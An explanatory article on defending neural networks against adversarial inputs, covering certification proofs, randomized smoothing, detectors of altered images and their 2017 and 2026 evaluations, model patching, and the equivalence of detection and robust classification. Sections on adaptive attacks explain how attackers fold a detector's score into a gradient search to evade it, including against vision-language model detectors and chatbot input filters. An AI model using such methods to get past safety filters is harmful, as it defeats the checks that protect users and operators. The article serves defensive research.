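# Detection and patching as complements to certification in defending neural networks against adversarial inputs

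## Adversarial inputs and the three defences: proof, detection and patching

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to make the network give a wrong or forbidden output. An input that no attacker has altered is called a clean input. Engineers defend against adversarial inputs in three broad ways. Certification proves that no attack of a stated kind can change the output. Detection tries to recognise attacks and reject them. Patching corrects the network after someone finds a failure.

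Adversarial inputs can make an otherwise accurate image classifier fail almost completely. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. The network classified 81.32% of clean test pictures correctly, but only 0.52% when they were attacked with AutoAttack, a standard attack program. The attack could shift every colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change a person would barely notice.

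With text, the attacker works by rewording. EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks, so a developer might put a small classifier in front of the chatbot to recognise the question. But a user can misspell "are you a robot?", swap a word or recast the whole sentence without changing its meaning. A variant chosen because the classifier misses it is an adversarial input. Such questions make up part of safeNLP, one of the problem sets that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes.

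### What the attacker may do

No defence works against every attack, so a claim about a defence needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, measured by a stated distance. Work on images often uses the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

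Budgets in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 are easy to confuse. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting all of them by 8/255 is a change of 8/255 in ℓ∞ but about 1.74 in ℓ2. A common ℓ2 budget is 36/255, or about 0.14. This looks more generous than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and it does let an attacker change a single colour value by 36/255, but spread evenly over the picture it allows a change of less than 1/255 per value. Neither budget contains the other, so a percentage measured under one is a poor guide to the other. A slight rotation fits within neither, because it changes many colour values by a lot, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover it.

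The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and may defeat a defence that looks strong against older attacks. Cullen and colleagues recount a typical sequence. Researchers countered one-step attacks by training networks on attacked examples, and others then devised attacks that take many steps. Researchers countered those with defensive distillation, which attackers then broke.

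### A certificate worked out by hand

A certificate ends that sequence for one threat model, because it proves that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. For example, a toy network with two inputs, a and b, might compute the score 2a − b and answer "yes" when the score is positive. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.7. An attacker who can change each input by up to ε does the most damage by lowering a and raising b, which reduces the score by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.1, the score cannot drop below 0.4, so the answer stays "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that square. At ε = 0.25, the lower bound is −0.05 and the proof fails. In this case an adversarial input does exist, since a = 0.35, b = 0.75 is within the attacker's budget and scores −0.05.

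Proofs can also fail for a bad reason. Practical networks have many layers with a nonlinear step between them, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Give the toy network one such layer:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b),  h₂ = ReLU(a − b),  score = h₁ − 2h₂

At the same input the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The simplest way to bound it is interval bound propagation, which pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer. At ε = 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.0. a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest score compatible with those ranges is 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the method cannot prove that the score stays positive.

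Yet no input in the square scores below 0.4. The calculation paired the smallest h₁, which occurs at a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, with the largest h₂, which occurs at a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, although no single input produces both. This kind of slack can build up more in deeper networks.

A verifier is a program that tries to produce a certificate. A good one splits the problem into cases to recover the precision that the intervals lost, a method called branch and bound. Where a is at least b, the score simplifies to 2a − b − 2(a − b) = b, which is at least 0.4. Where a is smaller than b, h₂ is zero and the score is 2a − b, again at least 0.4. The score is positive in both cases, so the certificate exists after all. The weakness of branch and bound is that n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the general problem is NP-complete,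 and no known method settles every instance in time polynomial in the network's size.

A missing certificate is therefore only weak evidence that a network is vulnerable. Melis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the network at each step and trains it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, it still classified 72.41% of pictures correctly, yet a leading verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds. They then trained a second network of the same design with an interval bound in the training objective, which favoured weights that are easy to bound. This network classified 68.39% of pictures correctly under attack and had a certified accuracy of 65.08%, the share of test pictures both classified correctly and certified at the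 given budget. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures was 79.21%, down from 88.67% for the first network.

Building the network so that its sensitivity is known beforehand avoids the search altogether. The toy score 2a − b falls by at most 3 for each unit of ε, so its Lipschitz constant for this distance is 3. Dividing the score of 0.7 by this constant gives a certified radius of about 0.23. Brau and colleagues survey ten years of work on layers that keep the constant at 1 however many are stacked. With several classes and the ℓ2 distance, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by √2 times the constant, so a single run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate. Standard attention layers, the core of the transformers behind today's language models, have no Lipschitz constant. Some substitutes do, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer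 certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

### Randomized smoothing

The methods so far depend on the network's weights and architecture. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and replaces its answer with a vote. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Let p_a be the probability that a noisy copy falls in the winning class and p_b the probability for the runner-up. By a theorem of Cohen and colleagues from 2019, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate, the winner stays the same for every input within the ℓ2 distance

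R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reasoning is that a small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and a slight move cannot overturn a large lead.

The theorem is exact, but the guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can compute p_a for a real network. The defender must estimate it from samples. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, the CIFAR-10 procedure uses 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the class and 10,000 more to estimate its probability. It then replaces the estimate with a lower bound, p_lower, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α = 0.001. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_lower, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_lower). The classifier abstains if p_lower is below one half.

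Suppose σ = 0.25 and the winning class takes 9,900 of the 10,000 votes. The lower bound is then about 0.9866 and the radius about 0.55. There is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender's own random noise gave a misleading sample and made the radius too large. If the bound is correct, the guarantee covers every alteration inside the radius, however it was chosen.

Sampling also limits the radius the method can certify. With these settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.80, and each answer requires running the network thousands of times. The network must also be able to classify noisy pictures, so Hedayatnia and colleagues work on a variant that cleans each copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

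### How far certification reaches in 2026

These are the recent figures for exact certificates on images. TinyImageNet and ImageNet are larger collections, with 200 and 1,000 classes. The recent ℓ2 results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to two billion weights. The older ℓ∞ figures come from later researchers' re-tuned version of plain interval training, a 2018 method. The older ℓ2 figures come from networks from 2021 (CIFAR-10) and 2023 (ImageNet).

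| Pictures and budget | Older certified accuracy | Recent certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the recent network | Source of the recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 55.99% | 66.04% | 83.54% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.28% | 40.39% | 54.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞, 1/255 | 19.82% | 28.35% | 41.89% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 61.4% | 81.7% | 92.7% | Hu and colleagues |
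| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | 35.0% | 41.2% | 57.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | 14.2% | 22.4% | 41.0% | Hu and colleagues |

Progress has been uneven. The 81.7% is partly due to extra training images from a generative model; without them, the best network of Hu and colleagues reached 73.2%. At 8/255, the budget in the opening example, ReLU networks have hardly improved, and the best one that Melis and colleagues compare reaches 35.84%. The 40.39% comes from SortNet, a specialised design with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) likewise treats Lipschitz methods as the undisputed leaders at that budget. Methods that use noise do better on large images. With σ = 0.50, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius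 of 1.5. All of these budgets are small. An ℓ2 distance of 1, spread over an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, amounts to about two thirds of a step per colour value.

Computing time now also limits certification. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network and a wider version of it, both at 2/255. The narrower network has the certified accuracy of 66.04% shown in the table, and the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the test pictures. The wider one has a better clean accuracy, 85.37%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, with 14.33% of the pictures unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. If every unresolved picture were safe, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower 72.62%, so these figures don't show which is harder to fool.

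α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in July 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second, settling 3,108 problems. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when the main track had 16 problem sets instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

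The 94% success rate largely reflects the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them come from safeNLP, whose two networks have about 4,000 weights each. A deliberately simple entrant, which runs one attack and then computes bounds without any case-splitting, settled 1,551 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 problems taken from the best certified image classifiers. The two networks in the vision transformer problem set have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights each, compared with billions in language models. The proposers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

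Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a newcomer with a late programming error. Rounding is a subtler concern, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. The competition's organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output its proof.

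### What detectors and model patches add

Even a flawless certificate shows only that the answer is stable around the input the network received, which an attacker may already have altered. In the earlier example with score 2a − b, suppose the clean input was a = 0.3, b = 0.8, giving a score of −0.2 and the correct answer "no". An attacker who changes each value by 0.3 can reach a = 0.6, b = 0.5, where the network answers "yes" and the certificate at ε = 0.1 is valid. If the attacker could change each value by at most 0.1, the certificate would guarantee that the clean input had the same answer, but nothing in the certificate enforces that limit. Cullen and colleagues' main criticism is that clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates, so having one is no evidence that an input is clean. They add that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where to search.

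A detector tries to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them before the network answers. Its basic drawback is that it also rejects some clean inputs, and the share it rejects is called the false-positive rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) shows the usual trade-off between catching attacks and accepting clean inputs. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, against a simple one-step attack, one detector caught every altered picture but rejected 13.0% of the clean ones, while another caught 93.1% and rejected 3.0%. In a service that handles a million clean inputs a day, a 3.0% false-positive rate would leave 30,000 of them unanswered. These rates also don't carry over to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector and against which detectors have a poor record.

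Robust accuracy with detection is the fair overall measure. It is the share of clean inputs that are classified correctly and for which every allowed altered version is either classified correctly or rejected. A network that rejects everything gets zero, because the clean input itself must be classified correctly. But a detector can cover inputs that certification alone cannot. Suppose the toy network rejects any input whose score lies between −0.1 and 0.1. At ε = 0.25 the input a = 0.6, b = 0.5 had no certificate, because its score could fall to −0.05. With the new rule, every altered version is either still classified "yes" or rejected. The drawback is that the network also rejects clean inputs whose scores lie in that band.

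A model patch, or repair, is a change to a trained network, or a component added to it, that is meant to correct known failures. The repair set consists of the inputs or regions that the patch must correct, and drawdown is the accuracy lost on other inputs because of the patch. In the toy case, suppose the repair set contains the input a = 0.35, b = 0.75, which scores −0.05 although the right answer is "yes". Changing the formula to 2a − 0.9b raises its score to 0.025 and corrects the answer. But the change also raises the score of a = 0.4, b = 0.85 from −0.05 to 0.035, and since the right answer there is "no", this new error adds to the drawdown. Some repair methods come with a proof that the repair set is now correct, while others have only test results as evidence.

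The word "patch" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. In a sticker attack, the attacker alters one small area of an image at will, for instance by gluing a printed pattern to a road sign. The literature calls this pattern an adversarial patch. Unlike the budgets above, this threat model limits where the attacker can make changes but not how large they are. In the toy network, it would mean replacing one input outright. Setting a to 0 takes the score from 0.7 to −0.5, and the certificate at ε = 0.1 does not cover a change that large.

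Because claims about defences vary so much, it helps to ask of each defence which inputs and which attacks it covers, what is claimed about the output, and whether anyone has proved that claim or only measured how often it holds.

To test the chatbot filter, safeNLP starts with known ways of asking whether one is talking to a machine and generates variants of each by altering characters, altering words, or having a language model rewrite whole sentences. It converts every variant into a list of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that holds all the variants of one question. The verifier then has 20 seconds to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box. A successful proof covers any rewording of the question whose numbers fall inside the box, including some that nobody has thought of yet. It doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside, however natural they sound, and it guarantees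 only the filter's verdict, not what the chatbot then replies. Only measurement can show how many of the questions people actually type fall inside the boxes.

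## Ten detectors of altered images and how they fared against informed attackers

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify attacked pictures correctly had failed, and several research groups had turned to detecting such pictures and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea and found that an attacker who knew how a detector worked could get past every one. They had to rebuild seven of the ten because the inventors had not released their code.

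### What the detectors measured

Three of the ten detectors were neural networks trained to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. One added a class for attacked pictures to the classifier. Another was a separate network that took the picture as its input, and the third took the classifier's activations, the numbers its inner layers produce.

Three more relied on statistics of the input. Two used principal component analysis, which rewrites a picture as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much ordinary pictures vary along each. In attacked pictures, the last patterns seemed to have unusual weights. One detector measured those weights, while the other defence kept only the first patterns. The third method compared a batch of incoming pictures with a batch of clean ones.

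Two detectors applied statistics to the classifier's activations instead. One ran principal component analysis on them layer by layer. The other measured how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer were to those of training pictures with the label the classifier had given it, on the theory that a picture of a cat altered to be classified as a lorry would still produce activations far from those of real lorries.

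The last two detectors disturbed the computation. One switched off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and flagged the picture if repeated runs disagreed. The other blurred the picture before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes.

### How they fared in 2017

Carlini and Wagner considered three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and mounts a fixed attack on the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and weights and mounts an adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the design and training method but not the weights, so they train a copy on different data, attack the copy, and hope the resulting images also fool the original.

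The images came from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could alter an image. It searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, so a detector was judged by how much larger it forced that change to be. Without a detector, the average change on MNIST was 2.05.

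The separate detection network caught 98% of fixed attacks on MNIST, but the perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time, with the average change to the image rising only to 2.31. Its inventors had made no claims about CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of fixed attacks meant also rejecting 40% of clean images.

The detector that read the classifier's activations caught 99% of attacks made with simple, older methods. Against a stronger fixed attack on CIFAR-10, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% but also rejected 28% of clean images. Their adaptive attack defeated it completely, and the average change to the images rose only from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

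Principal component analysis worked against fixed attacks on MNIST, but because of a quirk of that dataset. Its makers centred each digit on a larger grid, so the border pixels of clean images are almost always exactly zero, while a typical attack makes them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, the difference between clean and attacked images disappeared.

The dropout detector held up best. It caught 75% of strong fixed attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, and the first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60%. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to how they had written the attack's objective, and after they rewrote it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average change needed on CIFAR-10 was about five times as large as before, though still too small to see. Keeping the network's weights secret added little protection. On MNIST, images made against a copy of the dropout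 network fooled the original 90% of the time, and 98% once the attacker increased the change by 15%.

### Why knowledge of the detector matters so much

The toy network with the score 2a − b shows how this works. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.7 and the output is "yes". Suppose again that a detector rejects any input scoring between −0.1 and 0.1. An attack aimed only at the classifier stops as soon as the output flips, which takes a change of just over 0.233 to each value and leaves the score barely below zero. The detector catches every attack of this kind. An attacker who knows about the rejected range can evade the detector every time by continuing until the score drops below −0.1, which takes a change of just over 0.267 to each value, about 14% more.

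Many different alterations of a picture would fool a real network, and a fixed attack returns just one of them. Which one depends on how the attack program searches. A detector trained on the results learns to recognise what that program tends to produce, which may be a tiny part of what an attacker could produce.

Attack programs usually use gradients to calculate which small changes to a picture would most improve a numerical objective, then make those changes and repeat. If the attacker adds the detector's score to the objective, the same process leads towards pictures that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The attack then fails only if no such picture exists within the allowed amount of change or if the search misses it.

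Those two kinds of failure look the same in a table of results, as the first attempt on dropout showed. A detector's hit rate against an adaptive attack is therefore only an upper limit on its hit rate against the best possible attack, and a weak attack sets that limit far too high. Carlini and Wagner advised detector designers to test their own detectors with a strong attack, report the hit rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and use more datasets than MNIST. Better testing may not produce a better detector, however, because a 2022 theorem shows that detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

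### Detectors of 2026

Many of the newer detectors protect vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. CLIP, a common building block, scores how well a picture matches a phrase and can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a ship". Most of the signals these detectors use derive from those used in 2017.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) feeds CLIP's activations to three small trained scorers and averages the results, but a separate linear classifier can overrule the alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) scores each picture against 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and so on. It looks for odd patterns in the scores, and for scores that change too much when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far,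 2026) revives the use of a second network, training another classifier and rejecting the input if that classifier gives too little probability to the first one's answer. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests pictures in batches. It measures how widely their activations spread and how they respond to added noise, then compares the results with the same measurements on clean pictures.

The table gives their main results. AUC is the chance that a random attacked picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The figures for CLIP's activations are for ImageNet and the rest are for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budgets range from 3/255 to about 10/255, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors.

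| Signal | False-positive rate | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's activations | 0.027% | 99.48–100% caught | No result reported | Wan and Yang |
| Scores for 70 phrases | 5% | 92.85% caught; AUC 98.7% | AUC 82.4% | Vashagh and Razavi-Far |
| Agreement of a second network | 5.55% | No result reported | 42.8% caught (ℓ∞); 4.4% caught (ℓ2) | Vashagh and Razavi-Far |
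| Spread and noise response of ten pictures | 5% | 100% of batches caught | 81.8% of batches caught | Zhou and colleagues |

The second network's results look the worst, but it also had the hardest test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran three ℓ∞ attacks that targeted both networks at once, with 80 steps of search, and repeated the test for three training runs. Between 51% and 58% of the attacks got past, depending on the dataset. When they attacked four older kinds of detector in the same way, each through its own score, 97% to 100% got past. The improvement comes from training the second network on adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, leaving out that training raised the share that got past from 53.8% to 99.8%.

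The detector was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, though, and its protection mostly disappeared when the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. About 95% of those attacks evaded the detector on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of photographed house numbers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ℓ∞ attacks used in training never exceeded an ℓ2 size of about 1.74 on these images.

For the batch test, Zhou and colleagues adapted a standard many-step attack so that it also reduced the detector's measurements. The spread measurement alone had caught every batch of ten pictures, but under this attack it caught 18.6%. The noise measurement lost much less, and the two combined caught 99.8% of batches of 20 pictures. This result is encouraging, but the first adaptive attack on dropout also fell short in 2017, until Carlini and Wagner rewrote its objective. A more carefully designed attack might also do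 better against the batch test.

The result for the 70 phrases is harder to judge. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say the attack took the detector into account but give few details, and they report only the AUC, not the share of attacks caught at a usable threshold.

Giving an attack more steps does not guarantee a stronger test, either. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports an average AUC of 87.7% over four adaptive attacks on a detector moved from one classifier to another. The one-step attack evaded the detector better (AUC 83.6%) than the 100-step attack did (91.2%). All four attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and the researchers never varied that balance. The 100-step attack may have mostly worked on fooling the classifier, in which case the 87.7% average overstates how well the detector resists attack.

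Wan and Yang aimed all five of their attacks at the classifier alone, so they didn't test how their detector would fare against attacks designed to evade it too. The closest evidence comes from a simple linear classifier that reads activations, one of the older detector types tested alongside the second network. Adaptive attacks evaded it 98% to 100% of the time. Wan and Yang's combination of several scorers may be harder to evade, but its 99.48% detection rate against fixed attacks doesn't show that.

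Their false-positive rate is better supported. They set the threshold with 50,000 clean pictures, using a statistical rule that keeps the true rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and then counted 27 false alarms among 100,000 other clean pictures. The rule assumes that the clean pictures the detector is later used on come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for vision-language models (VLMs). It splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and counts those associated with attacks. With a threshold meant to reject 2% of clean pictures, it caught 97% of fixed attacks on average. When the developers fitted it on medical images and tested it on everyday ones, one result implied that it rejected 22 of 100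 clean pictures. They report no adaptive attack.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can produce mostly false alarms even if no attacker tries to evade it. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. It will flag 95 attacks and 9,999 clean inputs, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real.

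In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-positive rate and π the share of inputs that are attacks, then

share of alarms that are real = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real is roughly hπ/f, where h is the hit rate, π is the share of inputs that are attacks, and f is the false-positive rate. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% hardly changes this share, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth raises it about ninefold. This makes the low false-positive rate that Wan and Yang measured, 0.027%, valuable. At that rate, the same traffic would produce about 270 false alarms, and if the detector caught all 100 attacks, 27% of its alarms would be real. The second network, facing adaptive ℓ∞ attacks, would catch about 43 attacks and raise some 55,500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,300 would be real. The same calculation applies to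 filters on language models.

Testing in batches has the same problem. A million inputs make 20,000 batches of 50, and a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 1,000 false alarms. If the 100 attacks arrive at random, hardly any batch will contain more than one. Even against fixed attacks, Zhou and colleagues' detector caught only 35% of batches in which ten of the 50 pictures were attacked. The detector would be more useful against an attacker who sends many altered pictures in a short time.

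### What speaks for detectors

Detectors add little computation. Wan and Yang's detector reuses activations that CLIP already computes and takes 2.62 milliseconds per image. The protected network needs no retraining, so its answers to the inputs that pass are as accurate as before. Training for certification, by contrast, usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for Melis and colleagues.

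The detector with 70 phrases runs the image model four times and takes about 29 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence. A detector that reads activations has to be refitted when the developer replaces the classifier. In the *GraphRectify* experiments, a detector reused without refitting had an AUC of 29.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

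A detector can make attacks harder even when it cannot stop them. Dropout forced attackers to make changes five times as large on CIFAR-10. Attackers without access to the weights may need to send the service a long series of slightly different pictures to find one that works, and a detector that stores earlier queries can detect the series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a detector of this kind. An adaptive attack got past it only by adding so much noise that the alteration no longer served its purpose. This protection works only if the attacker has to experiment on the live service. Someone who trains a copy can experiment in private, as Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker did, and then send only the finished picture.

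Alarms also leave a record that can help identify an attacker. If a detector catches 95% of altered pictures, and each picture's chance of passing is independent, an attacker who sends 14 has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through. But on average about 13 of the 14 will raise an alarm, and a clean user would almost never set off that many in 14 pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. An operator who would never read 10,000 scattered alarms can still find the one account responsible for 13 of them, block it, and keep the pictures for repairing the network.

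## Why detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying them correctly

Imagine two new defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255, meaning that for 90% of pictures, no change to the colour values within that limit produces a wrong answer. Defence B can also reject pictures, and its reported robust accuracy with detection is 90% at twice that limit, 8/255. In 2022, specialists would have doubted A because the best classifier trained only on the standard pictures reached about 79% at 4/255. B would have been harder to judge because no detector had withstood attacks long enough to provide a reliable comparison. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

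### What counts as a failure

The robust risk of a classifier is the share of clean inputs for which an attacker could obtain a wrong answer. For a classifier f, a clean input x with correct label y, and a distance d,

robust risk at ε = probability that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y.

A detector has one more possible output, ⊥, meaning "rejected". This changes the definition to

robust risk with detection at ε = probability that f(x) ≠ y, or that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}.

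Subtracting this from 1 gives the robust accuracy with detection. Both risks depend on the worst alteration that exists within the budget, whether or not any attack program would find it.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector's robust risk with detection is β at distance ε. Tramèr's first theorem shows that the detector can be converted into a classifier that never rejects an input and has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. If rejections count as errors, the new classifier makes no more errors on clean inputs than the detector.

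The classifier runs the detector on the input x̂ and returns the label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on a clean input x, and an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an input the detector accepts, because x is one such input and is within ε/2 of x̂.

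The search may come across some other accepted input x′ first. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. The triangle inequality says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, so

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Any input within ε of x that the detector accepts gets the right label, so x′ does too. The classifier works without identifying the clean input the attacker started from.

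A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. The only clean inputs are 0, labeled "no", and 10, labeled "yes", and the detector rejects every other number. It catches any shift smaller than 10. A shift of exactly 10 can turn one clean input into the other, so no detector could catch it.

The classifier built for ε = 9.8 searches up to 4.9 in each direction. If the attacker moves 0 to 4, the search covers −0.9 to 8.9, finds only the 0 and correctly answers "no". If the attacker moves 0 to 6, the search covers 1.1 to 10.9, finds only the 10 and wrongly answers "yes", although the detector would have caught the change. An input at 5 is equally far from 0 and 10, so its position doesn't indicate which one it came from. Detection works for shifts below 10, but correction works only for shifts below 5.

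Engineers who send data over noisy lines have long known this rule. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can tell that there is an error because the result is not a valid message. Choosing the nearer valid message corrects a single flip, but two flips can turn 000 into 011, which is nearer to 111. Tramèr's classifier decodes in the same way, with clean pictures as the valid messages and the attacker's changes as the noise. However, the designer of a code can space the valid messages as far apart as the line requires, while no one can choose the distance between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs.

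### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, the second theorem shows that a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 can be converted into a detector with robust risk with detection of at most β at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

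If the classifier is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x, it gives every point within ε/2 of x the correct label, so the detector accepts x. If the detector also accepts an altered input x̂ up to ε away from x, the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must also give x̂ the correct label.

Tramèr states this theorem for any distance, but the proof requires the halfway point between two inputs to exist, as it does for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. If the distance is the number of changed letters in a word, two words one letter apart have nothing between them, and the proof fails.

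The detector also rejects every clean input too close to a boundary between labels, so its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 for the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public ranking. A detector built from this network would aim to cover 16/255, but it would reject at least 18% of clean images, all of which the network alone classifies correctly. In practice, a certificate could replace the search, but the detector would then reject even more inputs.

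### Why an impractical classifier matters

Neither construction is practical for a real network, because searching a neighbourhood for an input that a deep network accepts is as intractable as the problems that verifiers fail to solve. One might also object that the first theorem proves little, because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification is evidently possible.

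Tramèr replies that the theorem gives an explicit recipe for building the classifier, which needs no training pictures beyond those the detector used. All the extra computation happens when the classifier answers. The more one doubts that extra computing time alone can make a classifier robust, the more surprising a claim of a robust detector should therefore be. In 2022 the evidence suggested that robustness was limited by data. Schmidt and colleagues had proved in 2018 that, for a simple artificial task, robust classifiers need more training examples than ordinary ones, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reached 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures and failed only on new ones.

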